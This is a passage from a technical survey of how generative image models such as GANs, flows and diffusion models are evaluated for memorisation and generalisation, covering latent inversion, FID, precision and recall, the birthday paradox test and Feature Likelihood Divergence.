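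Donahue and colleagues proposed training the encoder $E$ together with the GAN and called the result BiGAN. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, independently proposed the same model under the name ALI. The discriminator receives an image and a code together. A real pair consists of a photograph and the encoder's code for it, and a generated pair consists of a random code and the generator's image:

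$$\min_{G,E}\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z), z))].$$

At the optimum, the encoder and generator are inverses of each other, even though the encoder never receives generated images and the generator never receives the encoder's codes. Suppose the encoder maps $x$ to $z$, but the generator maps $z$ to a different image. The pair $(x, z)$ could then only have come from the encoder, and a perfect discriminator would classify it with certainty. The encoder and generator can avoid this only if $G(E(x)) = x$ and $E(G(z)) = z$.

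Training falls short of the optimum in practice, and Donahue and colleagues found that the two networks were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones. When Dumoulin and colleagues reconstructed validation images, the results were sharp but often had the wrong colours or object positions, and in extreme cases a different object. The errors were worse on CIFAR-10 than on simpler datasets, which they took as a sign of underfitting. They also blended the codes of pairs of validation faces and got believable faces in between. This result suggests that the model isn't concentrated on its training examples, but it doesn't measure how well the model covers new ones.

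Joint training might also reduce mode dropping. Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on points from 25 separate clusters, training each kind of model ten times with random settings. On average, ALI covered 13.4 clusters (with a spread of 5.8) and the ordinary GAN covered 10.4 (with a spread of 9.2). If these spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 3 clusters has a standard error of about 3.4, so it is weak evidence. Dumoulin and colleagues also added encoders to the best GAN after training it, and its reconstructions were worse because it had dropped some clusters.

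### A near-optimal pair with meaningless codes

Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, prove that joint training of an encoder and a generator can come close to its optimum even when the generator produces only a limited number of images and the encoder ignores what the training images show. They assume that a small fraction of each image's pixels, say one in a hundred, contains random Gaussian noise, which would hardly be visible.

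Their encoder copies out the noisy pixels and uses them as the code. Their generator stores $m$ pictures drawn from the true distribution and divides the space of codes into $m$ equally probable blocks, one per picture. Given a code, it looks up the picture for that block and writes the code into the noisy pixels. In every pair, real or generated, the code therefore matches the noise in the image. The only remaining difference is that the generated pictures come from a finite list, and a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't exploit this if the list is long enough. A sufficient length is

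$$m = \frac{p\,\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{p\,\Delta L L_\phi}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that any such discriminator can gain. The constants $\Delta$, $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how large the objective can be and how sharply it can change.

With a million parameters, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all three constants set to 1, $m$ is about 26 billion. That is far fewer than the $10^{50}$ images that Gulrajani and colleagues suppose a typical distribution contains, but far more than the number in any dataset used to train these models. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a few thousand images would be enough for a GAN. It also shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

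Reconstruction can expose this solution only if the test starts from a real image, so evaluators should always include real images. Given a photograph, the encoder and generator return an unrelated stored picture with the photograph's noise written into it. A check on generated samples would not reveal the problem, because generating an image from a code and then encoding it returns the original code exactly.

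Experiments suggest that ALI's variety is also limited in practice. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) counted how many faces they had to generate before two were near-duplicates. A generator that chooses evenly among $N$ images is likely to repeat one after about $\sqrt{N}$ samples. An ordinary GAN needed about 400 samples, which suggests at most 160,000 distinct faces, and ALI needed about 1,000, which suggests at most a million. A million is five times the size of the training set, so ALI was not simply copying it, but that is still a small number for human faces.

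### Recovery errors on training and held-out images

Webster and colleagues used this search to test for overfitting. They found the best code for each of many training and held-out images, then compared the two sets of recovery errors. They summarised the comparison as the difference between the two median errors, divided by the held-out median. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of a discrepancy this large if both sets of errors came from the same distribution. They counted a probability below 1% as overfitting.

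The tests covered three GANs and several models trained to reconstruct images. Generative latent optimisation (GLO) has no discriminator. It assigns a fixed random code to each training image and trains the generator to reproduce the image from that code, which makes it a good positive control. The autoencoder GAN combines a reconstruction loss with an adversarial loss. The results below are for portraits from CelebA-HQ.

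| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Relative gap | Test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 2% | 0.94 |
| ResNet GAN | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 1% | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97% | below 0.01 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 76% | below 0.01 |
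| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 18% | below 0.01 |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 4% | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder GAN | 1,024 | 0.0852 | 0.1160 | 27% | below 0.01 |
| Autoencoder GAN | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16% | below 0.01 |
| Autoencoder GAN | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.1010 | 2% | 0.13 |

None of the ordinary GANs had a detectable gap, and a separate search that matched only the eyes or mouth found none in the Progressive GAN either. The models with a reconstruction loss had large gaps on small training sets. CycleGAN, which translates images from one set to another and back, did too, and its gap was 26% even on 4,096 portraits. Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is detectable in the hybrid models but not in pure GANs.

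The comparison confounds the type of model with the size of the dataset. The ordinary GANs trained on at least 26,000 portraits, and at that size the gap disappears for GLO and the autoencoder GAN too. Webster and colleagues couldn't train good GANs on smaller sets, but the adaptive augmentation that Karras and colleagues introduced a year later works with fewer than 1,500 images. Running the latent recovery test on a GAN trained this way would be much more informative.

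The gaps for the autoencoder GAN and CycleGAN are also hard to attribute to their generators. For these models, Webster and colleagues measured how well the trained networks reconstructed each image, instead of searching for a latent code. If an encoder overfitted, as VAE-50's probably did, it could therefore have caused some or all of either gap.

A GAN could also copy some photographs without failing the test, since a few copies hardly change the median error, just as they hardly change an average likelihood. With 1,800 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 1% level only when the two cumulative distributions differ by about 5 percentage points, so it could miss a GAN that had memorised one training image in twenty. Failed searches add noise that hides small gaps, and the main experiments used no restarts. For a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the reported median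 error was 0.070 on the network's own samples and 0.071 on held-out photographs, so the lack of a gap between training and held-out errors may only mean that the search failed. Inspecting the training images with the lowest errors would find isolated copies better.

Low error on held-out images doesn't show that a model is good, because the model may recover distorted images equally well. GLO trained on 26,000 portraits recovered unseen faces with about an eighth of the Progressive GAN's error, but it recovered slightly warped or corrupted faces just as well. The Progressive GAN's error rose from 0.034 to 0.047 on the distorted faces, so the images it could generate were more specific to real faces.

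### Finding what a GAN leaves out

If a GAN can't reproduce its own training images, the problem is missing content rather than overfitting. Wu and colleagues tested for this in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* using codes from annealed importance sampling. These codes are approximate draws from the posterior, the distribution of codes given the image, so they reflect both how well a code reproduces the image and how probable the code is under the prior. A plain search optimises only the reproduction.

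Wu and colleagues ran the sampled codes back through each generator. The VAEs reproduced nearly every digit, with a few poor results on test images and none on the training images examined. Like the GANs, the moment matching networks failed to reproduce some training and test digits, and twos were the hardest. Search error probably doesn't explain all of these failures, because a narrow gap between the two likelihood bounds means that the sampled codes are close to the true posterior. The larger GAN had the widest gap, so search error is harder to rule out for its failures. Wu and colleagues displayed only a few dozen digits, which is enough to show that modes are missing but not to estimate how many.

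Larger GANs trained on complicated scenes are harder to invert. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that searches for the code of a 15-layer Progressive GAN quickly got trapped in local minima, so they inverted only the later layers. An encoder first makes a rough guess at the code, and a search then adjusts the intermediate values that the early layers would pass to the later ones. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so anything they can't produce is also beyond the full GAN. But they can also produce images that the full GAN can't, so the method may miss some of the GAN's omissions.

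To choose photographs for this test, Bau and colleagues used a network that labels every pixel with an object type and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. People, cars and fences took up fewer pixels in the images from a GAN trained on churches than in the real ones. Reconstructions of photographs containing such objects left out large human figures entirely instead of drawing them badly, which explains how a GAN can drop content while its samples still look good.

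The method reproduced generated images almost perfectly, so the search works. However, it penalises intermediate values that are far from what the early layers produce. If a person is missing from a reconstruction, the later layers might still be able to produce one, but only from unusual inputs. This weakens the strict claim that the GAN cannot generate a person, but hardly matters for judging what it generates in practice.

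### How much the code determines the image

The generative information lower bound, which Alemi and Fischer (2018), in *GILBO*, introduced, uses an encoder without any real images. It estimates the mutual information between code and image, meaning how much someone learns about the code by looking at the image. The evaluator generates pairs of codes and images, trains an encoder $e(z \mid x)$ to predict a distribution over codes, and computes

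$$\text{GILBO} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}\left[\log\frac{e(z \mid x)}{p(z)}\right] \le I(X;Z).$$

The result is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable images the model can generate. A value near zero means that the code barely affects the output or that the model produces only a handful of images. For a generator that only reproduced the 50,000 MNIST training digits, the result would be $\log 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats.

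Alemi and Fischer computed the bound for 700 GANs and 100 VAEs on each of four datasets. On MNIST, the models with the best FID clustered around 11 nats, and FID got worse on either side. They call this suspicious, but allow that the models' capacity might just happen to be about that size. The evidence for memorisation is weaker than it looks. For three GANs trained on celebrity faces, the bound gave 41, 70 and 104 nats, but a much slower search for each image's code raised these to 87, 111 and 155. If the MNIST values are similarly loose, the true information could be well above 11 nats. The bound also doesn't depend on which images the model generates, so 50,000 new digits would give the same value as 50,000 copies of training digits.

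The three face GANs are better evidence of what the bound adds. All had an FID of 49, but their information ranged from 41 to 104 nats. When Alemi and Fischer encoded a generated face and decoded it again, the GAN with 104 nats returned practically the same face, while the one with 41 nats preserved only its general appearance. Even 41 nats is far more than the 12 nats needed to index the roughly 200,000 photographs in the dataset, so none of the three was just reproducing those photographs. But high information doesn't guarantee varied content. The generator that Arora and colleagues constructed writes its whole code into the noisy pixels, so its bound could be very large even if it had stored only a few pictures.

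### Inversion as a membership test

An attacker can use inversion to find out whether a particular photograph was in the training set. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes attacks on GANs and VAEs that use a network to search for the latent code that best matches the photograph. This resembles the latent recovery test applied to one image at a time. Like per-image likelihoods, it needs a baseline to tell memorised images from images that are easy to reconstruct.

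Researchers now apply the same idea to diffusion models. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) treats vulnerability to membership attacks as a practical measure of memorisation. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) starts generation from noise that carries semantic information about the image being tested. The results resembled the originals much more closely for training images than for other images, whereas purely random noise gave poor matches for both.

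Inversion can also reveal information that a check of the samples would miss. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmed GANs 2026* (2026), an entry in a challenge on synthetic CT scans, filtered out generated images that were too close to training images. This reduced visible copying, but an unfiltered model trained for only 100 epochs leaked substantially less under an inversion attack than its filtered variants. The entry suggests that shorter training left less information about individual scans in the weights, and filtering the output can't remove that information.

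## Scoring samples without rewarding memorisation

Inverting a GAN requires access to its weights and a separate search for every image. It is simpler to compute a single score from tens of thousands of generated images, as most published comparisons do. This works for any generator, with or without a density or an encoder, so papers use such scores to compare GANs with flows and autoregressive models. Most of these scores measure realism and variety, so a generator that reproduces its training images can score well.

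### The Inception Score and FID

Both scores use Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For the Inception Score (IS), write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels $y$ of a generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the average of these probabilities over all generated images. Then

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right).$$

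If the classifier is certain about every image and $K$ labels are equally common, every divergence is $\log K$ and the score is $K$. A generator that stored one clearly recognisable photograph per category could therefore approach the maximum of 1,000. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reports a score of only about 332 for real ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. It reports 339 for BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, with its codes restricted to a narrow range, which makes the samples cleaner but much less varied. The formula doesn't use real images, so the score can't measure whether the generated ones are new.

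FID does compare generated images with real ones. It takes 2,048 feature values from a late layer of the same classifier and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the real images ($p$) and the generated images ($q$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_p - \mu_q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_q - 2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_q)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on real images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 on generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

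FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features, so a feature that is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, has a distance of zero from a standard Gaussian. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from 512 images of noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other real photographs.

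That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the optimisation matched the reference photographs' own sampling error, while the other photographs had different sampling errors, which are large with only 512 images. In another of Chen's tests, two sets of real CIFAR-10 images were 24.3 apart with 2,000 images each and 1.99 apart with 25,000 each. FID scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of images. Even then, comparing raw scores can reverse a ranking, because the size of the bias depends on the model, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out.

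### How many images a score needs

Sampling error doesn't explain why the memorising baseline scores so well. Gulrajani and colleagues found that the baseline had a better FID than a GAN, even when measured against test images, while the GAN scored better with the independent critic. They attribute the difference to how many samples each score needs to detect a lack of variety.

Suppose that $m$ generated images are always enough to estimate some score to within $\varepsilon$, and that a poor generator only picks at random from $m^2$ images drawn from a rich one. About 61% of the time, a batch of $m$ images from the poor generator contains no repeats and is indistinguishable from a batch from the rich one. The estimates for the two generators must therefore often agree, so their true scores differ by less than $2\varepsilon$.

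Suppose the rich generator is the true distribution and the stored images are a training set of 50,000. The square root of 50,000 is about 224. If 224 samples are enough to estimate a score accurately, replaying the training set is almost optimal under that score, and a model can improve its score very little by generalising.

A score must require a large sample to measure generalisation, but that alone is not sufficient. FID requires tens of thousands of images, mainly to estimate a large covariance matrix, and a modest set of real photographs already has nearly the right covariance. Gulrajani and colleagues measured this by training a GAN on 32-by-32 ImageNet and counting how many stored training images it took to beat the GAN on each score.

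| Score | Stored images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|
| Inception Score | 32 |
| FID | 1,024 |
| Small critic | 32,768 |
| Full-sized critic | more than 1 million |

Even a very large sample can't confirm that a model covers the full distribution, but Gulrajani and colleagues don't think this matters much, because an application that only draws samples can't depend on full coverage either. They want a score that requires more variety than the training set has, which is feasible because a GAN can produce 50 million images in reasonable time.

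### Trained critics as benchmarks

The critic is a small network with three convolutional layers. It is trained from scratch for each evaluation, using the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, and its final loss is the score. Training takes 100,000 steps, each with 256 real and 256 generated images, for a total of about 25.6 million generated images. If the generator only replays 50,000 images, each appears about 512 times, so the critic can learn to recognise them individually. It can't do this with a GAN that rarely repeats an image. The critic is sensitive to memorisation because it overfits, so a network with a quarter of the channels was much worse at detecting memorisation.

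The critic can also memorise the real images. With a test set of 10,000, each image comes up about 2,560 times, which inflates every score. To test whether this affects rankings, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs with random settings and scored each against 10,000 held-out images and against 1.29 million. The two scores were strongly correlated, which suggests that memorisation doesn't much affect comparisons between GANs, but they didn't test any other kind of model.

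This method trains a new critic for each set of real images, whereas the 2017 experiment used an independent critic to score images it hadn't trained on. The new method's bias is therefore the same for training and test sets of equal size. A GAN with 18 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images, had a substantial gap between its training and test scores. Both scores kept improving throughout training, so the gap was no reason to stop early.

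The results for different families are harder to accept. All the models below trained on CIFAR-10, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Critic score on test images |
|---|---|
| GAN | 12.97 |
| Memorising baseline | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | 16.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 18.11 |

By this measure, an autoregressive model generalises worse than a list of training images, although held-out log-likelihood would rank the list last, at minus infinity. Gulrajani and colleagues suggest that the GAN may win simply because its training objective is similar to the benchmark. They also selected models unevenly, reporting the best of 64 GANs with different settings but training only ten copies each of the other two models, using their published settings.

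Randomness in the critic's training has little effect on scores. Fifty evaluations of one GAN had a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the mean. But changing the critic's architecture changes what it measures, and different software or even driver versions can shift the results, so scores from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same implementation. A critic benchmark is most useful for comparing GANs with each other and with the memorising baseline, but it is not a neutral way to compare GANs with likelihood-based models.

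### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A single score can't show whether a model is bad because its images look wrong or because some kinds of image are missing. Several metrics separate these problems by comparing neighbourhoods in a feature space. They place a ball around each real image's features that reaches the $k$-th nearest other real image, then do the same for the generated images, using distances to other generated images.

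| Metric | Definition | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images inside at least one real ball | Fidelity |
| Recall | Share of real images inside at least one generated ball | Variety |
| Density | Average number of real balls around a generated image, divided by $k$ | Fidelity |
| Coverage | Share of real balls containing at least one generated image | Variety |

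Density and coverage refine precision and recall to reduce the influence of outliers. Suppose the real images have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and $k = 1$. The ball around 20 extends to its nearest neighbour, 3, so its radius is 17. A generated image at 10 resembles none of the real images, but it counts as fully precise because it falls inside that ball. Its density value is 1, compared with 2 for an image at 1.5, which lies in two balls. Recall is vulnerable to outliers among the generated images, because a single outlier can have a very large ball that contains many real images. Coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around real images.

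These metrics remain common, and *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) lists all four. They can help diagnose mode dropping but can't detect memorisation. A baseline that replays the whole training set has perfect precision, recall and coverage when the reference images are the training set. It scores as well against held-out images as new photographs would, because the training set is a fair sample.

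Precision and recall can mislead even when used as intended, to measure fidelity and diversity. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, computed precision for eight CIFAR-10 models using two feature networks, Inception and DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels. With DINOv2, ACGAN-Mod had the highest precision, 0.76, although this older GAN's samples were mostly implausible and its recall was 0.00. With Inception, it had the lowest precision of the eight. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that models with high precision didn't consistently produce the images that people mistook for real ones. They conclude that precision probably measures more than fidelity, and that recall doesn't measure only diversity.

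### The birthday paradox test

In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Arora and Zhang used the same reasoning to test ordinary GANs and ALI. They draw a batch of $s$ samples, have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and check by eye whether any pair shows practically the same image. They repeat this with new batches to find the batch size $s$ at which half of the batches contain a duplicate.

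If a generator chooses evenly among $N$ images, the probability that a batch contains no duplicate is about $e^{-s^2/2N}$. Setting this to one half gives

$$N \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2}.$$

The ordinary GAN trained on celebrity faces had even odds of producing a duplicate in a batch of about 400 samples, so $N$ is about 160,000/1.386, or 115,000. Arora and Zhang's figure of 160,000 comes from the rougher rule $N \approx s^2$, which Borji also gives. As a check, 115,000 equally likely faces would produce a duplicate in 83% of batches of 640 samples. The observed figure was 90%, which is good agreement given how approximate the counts are.

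The faces are not equally likely, so 115,000 is an effective number rather than a count. A single face that made up 0.42% of the output would cause duplicates in half of all batches of 400, even if the generator never repeated anything else. Arora and Zhang point out that such an uneven generator would be faulty too. The number is an upper estimate in one respect, because a better program for finding similar pairs could only find more duplicates.

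Duplicates show that the generator repeats itself, but they don't show whether it copied its training data. The test compares generated images only with each other, and a generator with few distinct outputs could still produce only new faces. When Arora and Zhang looked up the training images closest to the duplicates, they found visibly different pictures. A generator that simply reproduced all 200,000 or so training photographs would need batches of about 530 to have an even chance of a duplicate, so it would appear more varied than the GAN on this test.

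The effective number of distinct images varied widely between categories in a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. For cars and frogs, 50 samples were enough for even odds of a duplicate, which implies only about 1,800 distinct images, fewer than the 5,000 training images in each category. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500 samples, which implies about 180,000. An average over all ten categories would have hidden the low diversity of the cars and frogs.

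Arora and Zhang also trained face GANs that differed only in discriminator size. Variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude, but the result fits the theory that a discriminator with limited capacity can't force a generator to produce more than a limited number of distinct images.

The test is of little use for comparing model families. Samples from a variational autoencoder were too blurry for people to tell whether two of them showed the same face. In a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and such images made up about 5% of the output. The test needs sharp samples of subjects in which people can reliably recognise duplicates.

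### Training a classifier on generated images

If a model has learned what each category looks like, its samples should be good enough to train a classifier. Ravuri and Vinyals test this with the classification accuracy score. They replace every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same category, train a standard classifier on the generated images, and measure its accuracy on real validation photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five highest-ranked labels.

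| Training images | Resolution | Top-5 accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 | 91.5% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 65.9% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 77.6% | 38.05 |
| Real | 128 | 88.8% | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 64.4% | 4.22 |
| Hierarchical autoregressive model | 128 | 77.3% | 46.05 |

VQ-VAE-2 is a variational autoencoder that generates its codes autoregressively, so both models compared with BigGAN-deep were trained on likelihoods or likelihood bounds. Each scored about 12 percentage points higher than BigGAN-deep despite a much worse FID.

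Much of the GAN's deficit comes from a lack of variety in its images. A classifier trained on them never correctly recognised a real balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised some real images in every category, and was more accurate than the GAN's classifier in 87.6% of categories. Restricting the GAN's codes to the narrow range that gave it a better Inception Score than real photographs cut its classifier's top-5 accuracy to 13.2%.

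Ravuri and Vinyals also found that FID heavily penalises harmless changes. They passed real training photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder, which returned almost identical pictures. These reconstructions had an FID of 8.69, worse than the GAN's 7.42 at its best setting for FID. But a classifier trained on the reconstructions reached 89.5% accuracy, while one trained on the GAN's samples at that setting reached 63.0%.

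The advantage of likelihood-based models didn't hold on CIFAR-10. Two GANs reached 71.9% and 76.4%, while PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, reached only 64.0%. Because PixelCNN gives exact probabilities, Ravuri and Vinyals could also classify each photograph directly, by choosing the category that made it most probable. This gave 60.1%, so the low score reflects the model and not a badly trained classifier. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence about three particular models, and against using FID to compare them, but it doesn't show that likelihood-based models are better than GANs in general.

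The memorising baseline gets the same score as the real data, since its samples are the real data. This test can also miss bad samples. If half of a model's samples were noise, the classifier could still learn the right labels from the other half. Ravuri and Vinyals therefore added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it. Copies would contribute nothing new, so an improvement would be evidence of novelty. The best result was a gain of about 0.2% in top-5 accuracy, from BigGAN-deep images with little variety, and most other additions made the classifier worse. Ravuri and Vinyals attribute the weak results to underfitting, which leaves the augmentation test uninformative until generators are much better than those of 2019.

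### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) extends held-out likelihood to models that have no density of their own. Jiralerspong and colleagues build a density from the generated samples, and they design it so that copying training images lowers the held-out likelihood.

They first convert all images into features, using DINOv2 by default. They then centre a Gaussian on each of $m$ generated images. Write $\phi$ for the feature network, $d$ for the number of features and $x_j$ for the generated images. The density at an image $x$ is

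$$p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x);\,\phi(x_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I\big).$$

So far this resembles the kernel density estimates that work badly on pixels, except that each Gaussian has its own width $\sigma_j$. In the third step, the program chooses the widths that maximise the likelihood of the training images. If a generated image's Gaussian has to account for only one training image, at distance $\delta$, the best width is $\delta/\sqrt{d}$. A near-copy has a tiny $\delta$, so its Gaussian becomes very narrow and concentrates around the copied image.

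The last step scores held-out images that played no part in fitting the widths:

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\log p_\sigma(\text{test images}) - C,$$

where the log-likelihood is an average per image. The constant $C$ sets the score of an ideal generator to zero, and Jiralerspong and colleagues estimate it by letting one half of the training set stand in for the generated images. Lower scores are better.

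The penalty on a copy is severe. For example, an ordinary sample might be equally far from its nearest training image and a test image, while a copy is just as far from the test image but ten times closer to its nearest training image. With DINOv2's 1,024 features, the copy's Gaussian gives the test image a log-density about 48,000 nats lower than the ordinary sample's does, so the copy adds practically nothing to the mixture's density there. If a generator only copies, all its Gaussians are very narrow, and every test image gets a very low likelihood.

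If only some of the samples are copies, however, the remaining Gaussians still cover most test images, so the score changes much less. Jiralerspong and colleagues confirmed this by degrading good samples in different ways. Blurring them worsened the score most, replacing them with repeats of each other worsened it less, and replacing them with training images worsened it least, except when every sample was a copy. They defend this order by arguing that a generator that sometimes copies can still be useful. But this order means a good FLD score doesn't rule out a fair number of copies.

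"Feature Likelihood Divergence: Evaluating the Generalization of Generative Models Using Samples" recommends measuring overfitting by subtracting the FLD on held-out images from the FLD on training images. A negative result means the samples fit the training images better than the held-out ones. In a controlled test, a diffusion-like model's samples were gradually replaced with training images, and the same blur, crop or colour change was applied to both. The FLD gap detected the copying under every transformation, although less clearly under large ones. The corresponding gap in FID was small and erratic.

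The gaps of real models depend on the feature network, as these results for CIFAR-10 show.

| Model | Kind | FLD (DINOv2) | Gap (DINOv2) | Gap (Inception) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN-Mod | GAN | 24.22 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 6.86 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| iDDPM | diffusion | 5.63 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 5.58 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| PFGM++ | diffusion-like | 4.58 | −0.35 | 0.06 |

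With DINOv2 features, better models tend to have larger gaps. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this overfitting benign because the held-out scores are also good. With Inception features, two of the best models appear not to overfit. The DINOv2 result is more plausible, since Stein and colleagues found exact copies of CIFAR-10 training images among the samples of most models they checked. However, the percentage of collapsed Gaussians, a measure from an earlier version of FLD, correlated poorly with the number of copies they found. FLD's gap may indicate overfitting in a model as a whole, but it doesn't measure how many copies the model produces.

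FLD now appears alongside FID in work on flows. Ruscio and colleagues use both to compare their normalizing flow maps, invertible networks that jump between noise levels, with iTARFlow, a likelihood-trained flow. The models in their comparison table all have 122 to 127 million parameters and were trained on 64-by-64 ImageNet.

| Model | Invertible in practice | FID | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTARFlow | no | 4.89 | 6.98 |
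| Flow map trained by matching distributions | yes | 4.59 | 6.78 |
| Flow map trained by regression | no | 3.60 | 3.15 |

FLD applies to all three models because it uses only their final images. Held-out likelihood would not give a fair comparison, since iTARFlow has exact densities only for noised images and the regression-trained flow map loses its invertibility to numerical error. FID and FLD rank the models in the same order but differ on the size of the improvement. The best model lowers FID by about a quarter and FLD by more than half. The FLD scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from better-looking images and how much from novelty.

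### How the feature network favours one family

Apart from the critics, nearly all of these scores use a pretrained network to measure how similar images are. To test whether Inception is a fair choice of network, Stein and colleagues generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and asked more than 1,000 paid participants to tell generated images from real ones. The share of wrong answers measures how realistic a model's images are. Diffusion models did best on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on faces, but FID often ranked GANs ahead.

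Jiralerspong and colleagues later scored samples from the same collection. For 256-by-256 ImageNet, they used the same formula with two feature networks. Only the order within each column is meaningful, because the networks produce features on different scales.

| Model | Kind | Distance with Inception (FID) | Distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.51 | 150.27 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.53 | 62.42 |
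| GigaGAN | GAN | 3.83 | 156.40 |
| LDM | diffusion | 3.95 | 82.42 |
| MaskGIT | masked transformer | 5.36 | 144.23 |
| RQ-Transformer | autoregressive | 9.41 | 212.99 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 are almost equally far from the real images when measured with Inception, but the GAN is more than twice as far when measured with DINOv2. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each category and ruled out the possibility that people preferred the diffusion models because those models had traded variety for realism. GigaGAN's variety within categories was further from that of real images than most diffusion models' was, yet its FID was better.

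Inception was trained to classify ImageNet images, and Stein and colleagues found that its features largely exclude information that doesn't help separate ImageNet's categories. In portraits, the regions that most affected FID were usually outside the person's face. DINOv2's features reflected the whole structure of an image, and distances based on them agreed much better with people's judgements. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2 in FID and all similar metrics.

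Flows produced the least realistic images of any family in the study, but they appeared only on CIFAR-10 and the study predates TARFlow and its successors, so it doesn't show how current flows compare. It also measured only realism, so a network whose scores match people's judgements can still reward copying. Jiralerspong and colleagues show that the memorising baseline beats the best models on test images with DINOv2 features too.

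Inception poses a further problem on ImageNet because it was trained on the same photographs as the generators. When FLD was computed with Inception features, several models scored below zero, which is better than the supposedly ideal score. Jiralerspong and colleagues suspect that Inception responds differently to images it was trained on. If so, some of the apparent train–test gap on ImageNet comes from the feature network rather than the generator.

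By 2026, researchers had lowered FID so far that it no longer measured progress. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the ImageNet training set, and that many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a generator directly on FID and reached 0.72. *FeaTok* (2026) recounts that this kind of training lowered one model's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 without producing the best samples, and that training on newer feature networks improved the structure of objects but made FID worse.

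An FID below that of real photographs doesn't prove that a generator copied its training images. During this extra training, the generator received only the mean and covariance of the training images' features. A generator that matches those statistics more closely than a new set of photographs does has overfitted to the metric, but it need not have stored any of the images.

Yang and colleagues propose averaging a ratio over six feature networks. For each network, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it, so real photographs score 1. Their best model scores 1.89, which leaves room for improvement. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) adds a standard machine-learning precaution by training on the features of three networks and testing on three others, so that a model can't score well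 by exploiting the quirks of the networks it trained on.

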